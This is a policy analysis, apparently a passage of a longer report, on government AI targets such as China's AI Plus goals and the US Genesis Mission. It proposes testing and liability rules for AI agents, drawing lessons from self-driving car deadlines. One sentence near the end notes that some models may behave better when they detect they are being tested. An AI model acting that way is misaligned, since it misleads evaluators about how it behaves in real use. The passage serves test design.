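
Funding may determine what happens next. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. Gil said funding limited the mission's scale. Over the same year, officials raised the number of challenges from 26 to 33.

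The European Union wants 75 percent of companies to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. A company that only rents cloud storage would count, so the EU could meet this goal with little AI, much as China met its combined target for Levels 2 and 3 with Level 2 cars alone. Britain plans to increase its public computing capacity for AI research twentyfold by 2030, an institutional goal that the government can meet by buying computers.

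| Goal | Kind | Due | Position in early December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: level with the world's most advanced AI | Capability | 2020 | No agreed test | Cannot be judged |
| China: core industry above 400 billion yuan | Adoption | 2025 | Over 1.2 trillion, by an official institute's estimate | Met |
| China: first AI laws and regulations | Institutions | 2025 | Rules for particular uses | Met on its loose wording |
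| China: core industry above 1 trillion yuan | Adoption | 2030 | Passed by 2025 | Met early |
| China: AI devices and agents above 70 percent | Adoption | 2027 | No agreed measure | Not yet due |
| US: list of at least 20 challenges | Institutions | January 2026 | 26 published in February | Met |
| US: plan for outside data and its security | Institutions | March 2026 | Related security plan unfinished on 27 March | Possibly moved |
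| US: first working platform | Institutions | August 2026 | Recorded demonstration in July | Met in name at least |
| US: double research productivity | Capability | About 2035 | Officials describe the goal in different ways | Not yet due |
| EU: 75 percent of firms using cloud, big data or AI | Adoption | 2030 | AI not necessary to qualify | Not yet due |

### Seventy percent of what?

China's most ambitious adoption goal comes from the "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council (2025) released on 26 August 2025. The policy calls for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. An agent is software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. The devices include AI phones and computers, robots, wearables, smart-home equipment and connected cars. In the Chinese text, the goal also covers "other applications".

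The policy doesn't specify what the 70 percent is a share of. *China unveils roadmap for AI integration across the economy* (2025), from China's state broadcaster CGTN, applied it to smart devices alone. The newsletter Geopolitechs took it to mean that over 70 percent of people would use such products daily. The Berlin think tank MERICS interpreted it as 70 percent penetration for devices, agents and applications, and called the targets "lofty".

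The choice of measure decides whether China is on course:

- **New cars:** More than 70 percent of new passenger cars had Level 2 in the first half of 2026, so if that makes a car a smart device, this part of the goal is already met.
- **New phones and computers:** A ministry official said that makers shipped over 100 million AI devices in the same six months, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Chinese buyers take roughly 160 million phones and computers in half a year, so perhaps 60 percent of new ones qualify.
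- **People with a device:** At that pace, makers would ship about 470 million between the policy's release and the end of 2027, enough for a third of the population.
- **Factories:** The same official put the use of AI among major manufacturers at just over 30 percent.

In May 2026, nine months after the State Council set the goal, the industry ministry and other departments introduced national standards that define and grade AI devices and set out how to test them, according to China Electronics News. The standards help establish what counts as an AI device, but someone still has to decide whether the 70 percent refers to a share of people, households, firms or sales. The same trade paper had earlier treated the target as a forecast, calling the 70 percent an "optimistic estimate" (China Electronics News (2025)).

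### Where driving is a good guide

AI strategies share three weaknesses with the plans for self-driving cars. One is that their wording is often vague, as the 70 percent goal shows. "The world's primary AI innovation centre" is no easier to check than Germany's "largest" operating area.

Safety rules also tend to come later than the targets. AI Plus sets numbers and years for adoption but not for law and security. A follow-up plan for factories, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET), is similar. It sets targets of 1,000 model enterprises and the deep use of three to five general-purpose AI models, but its only commitment on safety governance is to "enhance" it. Local officials who want a good report will probably spend their time on the goals that have numbers.

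The same body often both promotes and judges the technology. China's planning agency, which drafted the smart-car strategy, also coordinates AI Plus. The US Department of Energy builds the Genesis platform and reports to the president on how well it works. The consortium for automated highways had a similar conflict in the 1990s.

### Where it isn't

Self-driving cars were nearly always late, but some AI systems have arrived early. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest tier came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. Within a year the best scores were several times higher. A planner who applied the slip ratios for cars to AI capability would have been badly wrong. Progress may not be this fast on every task, though, because mathematics problems have answers that people can check, while nobody can list everything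 a car may meet on the road.

A date can be too late as well as too early. The 2017 plan paired each target for the industry's size with a stage of lawmaking, so "more comprehensive" AI laws were due in 2030, when the industry was to reach a trillion yuan. The industry reached that size by 2025, but the date for the laws stayed the same. A government that ties its safety rules to a year assumes that the technology will develop on schedule. It would be safer to tie them to an event, such as the technology reaching a certain number of users.

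Benchmarks also become less informative over time. A kilometre driven without a crash is just as informative next year, but a test stops distinguishing between models once the best ones solve nearly all of it or its questions leak into their training data. If scores rose as fast as they did on FrontierMath's hardest tier, a target score on a named benchmark could become meaningless before the 28-month first stage of AI Plus ended.

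A general AI model also has no operational design domain. Regulators could confine China's first Level 3 cars to low speeds on named roads, but the same language model may draft contracts, advise patients and write software. Regulators can partly make up for this by limiting what a model may do in a particular service. For example, a bank could let it read accounts but not move money. This works less well for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove the limits.

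Failures of AI models can also spread much further than failures of vehicles. A town can stop a bus, and Baidu's shared fault in Wuhan affected about 100 cars. In July 2024 a faulty update that did not involve AI, from the security company CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A fault in a widely used model could reach as many users on the same day. Waymo could recall its own software, but a developer can't recall a model that people have already copied. This difference is especially important in China, where the State Council encourages open models in AI Plus.

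### Six rules for a dated goal

Governments should set a date for testing a technology but leave its release date open. DARPA promised only to hold its desert race, so when every vehicle failed in 2004, it could run another. Companies can fairly complain that a test date doesn't give them a launch year to plan products around, which Xiaomi's Lei Jun wanted. A deadline for regulators to approve or reject a release would partly address this. AI companies also need less notice than carmakers because they can change their products by changing software.

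Officials should define what counts toward a goal before they start counting. Japan beat its target of 50 places if trials are included, but fell far short if only permits are. But definitions go out of date quickly in AI, and companies can see from them the minimum they have to build. A ministry that defined an AI phone by chip speed in 2025 might find by 2027 that nearly every phone qualified. It could update the definition as long as it kept publishing the old count beside the new one, which would mean doing the survey twice.

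Governments should publish each revision with the old wording, the new wording and the reason. Japanese readers have to search three series of documents to find out what happened to a 2020 target. This rule could backfire, because a minister who has to explain a delay has more reason to keep a bad date, as NASA's managers did with Node 2, or to choose a vaguer goal next time. A yearly review of every date would make changes routine and less embarrassing, but it would also give lobbyists a yearly opportunity to influence the dates, and California's carmakers used their opportunities successfully.

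The body that decides whether a system is ready should be separate from the one responsible for meeting the date. At NASA, the same managers were responsible for the shuttle's schedule and its safety. Many of the people who understand the newest AI models work for the companies that make them, so a separate body would need enough money to hire experts. It may also refuse approval too often, because the public will blame it for an accident but not for a useful product that never appeared. It should have to publish its reasons and decide by a deadline.

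The government should set in advance which events will stop a service and what has to happen before it restarts. When China let robotaxis return after the stoppage in Wuhan, outsiders couldn't tell which test the companies had passed. A list of such events makes it harder to play down a known problem, as NASA did when it recorded the loss of foam as an ordinary task. But no list will cover everything, and the worst AI failure may well be one that nobody imagined. A list could even encourage a company to describe an incident as just outside it. Regulators should therefore also keep a general power to stop a service.

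Safety rules should be in force before the target falls due. China's binding standard for Level 3 comes 18 months after its target date for producing such cars at scale. One objection is that Germany wrote its rules so early that it had no vehicle to test them on. Another is that a country that waits for rules may fall behind one that doesn't. Governments also postpone rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the EU's requirements for high-risk AI, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. One remedy is to delay the target by a month for every month the rules are late, which gives officials who want to meet the target a reason to finish the rules.

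Applying all six rules makes sense for systems that act on their own and whose failures are hard to find in testing. A target for sales of AI phones mainly needs a definition, because a disappointing phone does little harm.

### Rewriting the 70 percent goal

The AI Plus goal for 2027 mixes phones, cars and agents. Suppose the State Council had applied the rules in August 2025 and concentrated on agents, which can do the most harm. The goal might have looked like this:

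1. By 31 December 2027, 70 percent of adults in China will have used an AI agent in the past month. An agent is software that completes a task of several steps in other programs for its user. Phones, computers and cars will have separate counts.
2. By 30 June 2027, companies will be able to enter agents for a public test if they want them to spend money, send messages or change official records without asking the user each time. No date applies to the release of these agents.
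3. A testing institute that answers to neither the planning agency nor the industry ministry will publish its decision within two months of the test.
4. An agent passes if the test shows, with 95 percent confidence, that it takes an unauthorised action in fewer than one task in 10,000.
5. If one fault harms more than 1,000 users in a day, the agent will lose its permission to act alone until the institute has tested the repair.
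6. Rules on testing and liability will take effect before the test begins. For every month they are late, the dates for the test and the 70 percent move by a month. If half of adults use agents before the rules exist, the government will issue interim rules within three months.
7. Each June the State Council will publish any changed date beside the old one, with the reason.

The survey wouldn't need a new organisation. China's internet information centre, CNNIC, already publishes a national survey twice a year, and its *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026) covers generative AI. CNNIC is close to the internet regulator, so it would be worth paying a university for an occasional check.

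The test in item 4 is far quicker than its equivalent for cars. By the same rule of three used for crash rates, an agent would need to complete about 30,000 tasks without an unauthorised action to meet a limit of one in 10,000. At ten minutes a task, that is 5,000 hours, which 100 copies of the agent could finish in about two days. RAND's 100 cars would have needed 12.5 years without a death. The comparison slightly favours the agents, because one in 10,000 is a lax limit. A service that handled 100 million tasks a day could pass and still take up to 10,000 unauthorised actions a day. For a limit of one in 10 million, the institute would need 30 million tasks, which would take 10,000 copies about three weeks.

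The test is harder than the arithmetic because its tasks would have to resemble real ones, including the tricks people use to steal money through the agent. Some models may also behave better when they detect that they are being tested. The institute could reduce both problems by adding tasks from real use, with the users' consent, and by continuing to check agents after approval.

### What it would cost

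The delay would affect agents that act alone. The ministries took nine months after the AI Plus policy to define AI devices, so a definition of an agent might have been ready in May 2026. If officials drafted the rules in the same period and gave companies 11 months' notice, as they did with the driving standard, the rules would have taken effect in April 2027. With two months for the test and two for the decision, the first agents would have been approved in August 2027, 24 months after the policy. Under the original goal, a company could have released them at once.

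| Step | Months | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| Define an agent and draft the rules | 9 | May 2026 |
| Notice before the rules take effect | 11 | April 2027 |
| Public test | 2 | June 2027 |
| Decision | 2 | August 2027 |

Two years is a long time in AI, and Chinese companies could reasonably object if American rivals were selling such agents in the meantime. But 11 of those months are the notice carmakers get, and carmakers may have to change sensors and brakes. Three months might be enough for software, which would cut the total to 16 months. If the ministries had written the definition and the rules before the State Council announced the goal, companies would have waited only seven months after the announcement. The announcement would have come later, though, which is probably why governments seldom work in this order.

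Companies could also sell agents during the wait as long as a person approved each payment, message or change to a record. These agents would count toward the 70 percent and would do much of the useful work. They would share a weakness with Level 2 cars, because people who have approved a hundred correct actions soon approve the next without reading it. The testing institute would have to examine this too, for example by adding wrong payments to trials and counting how many users approve.
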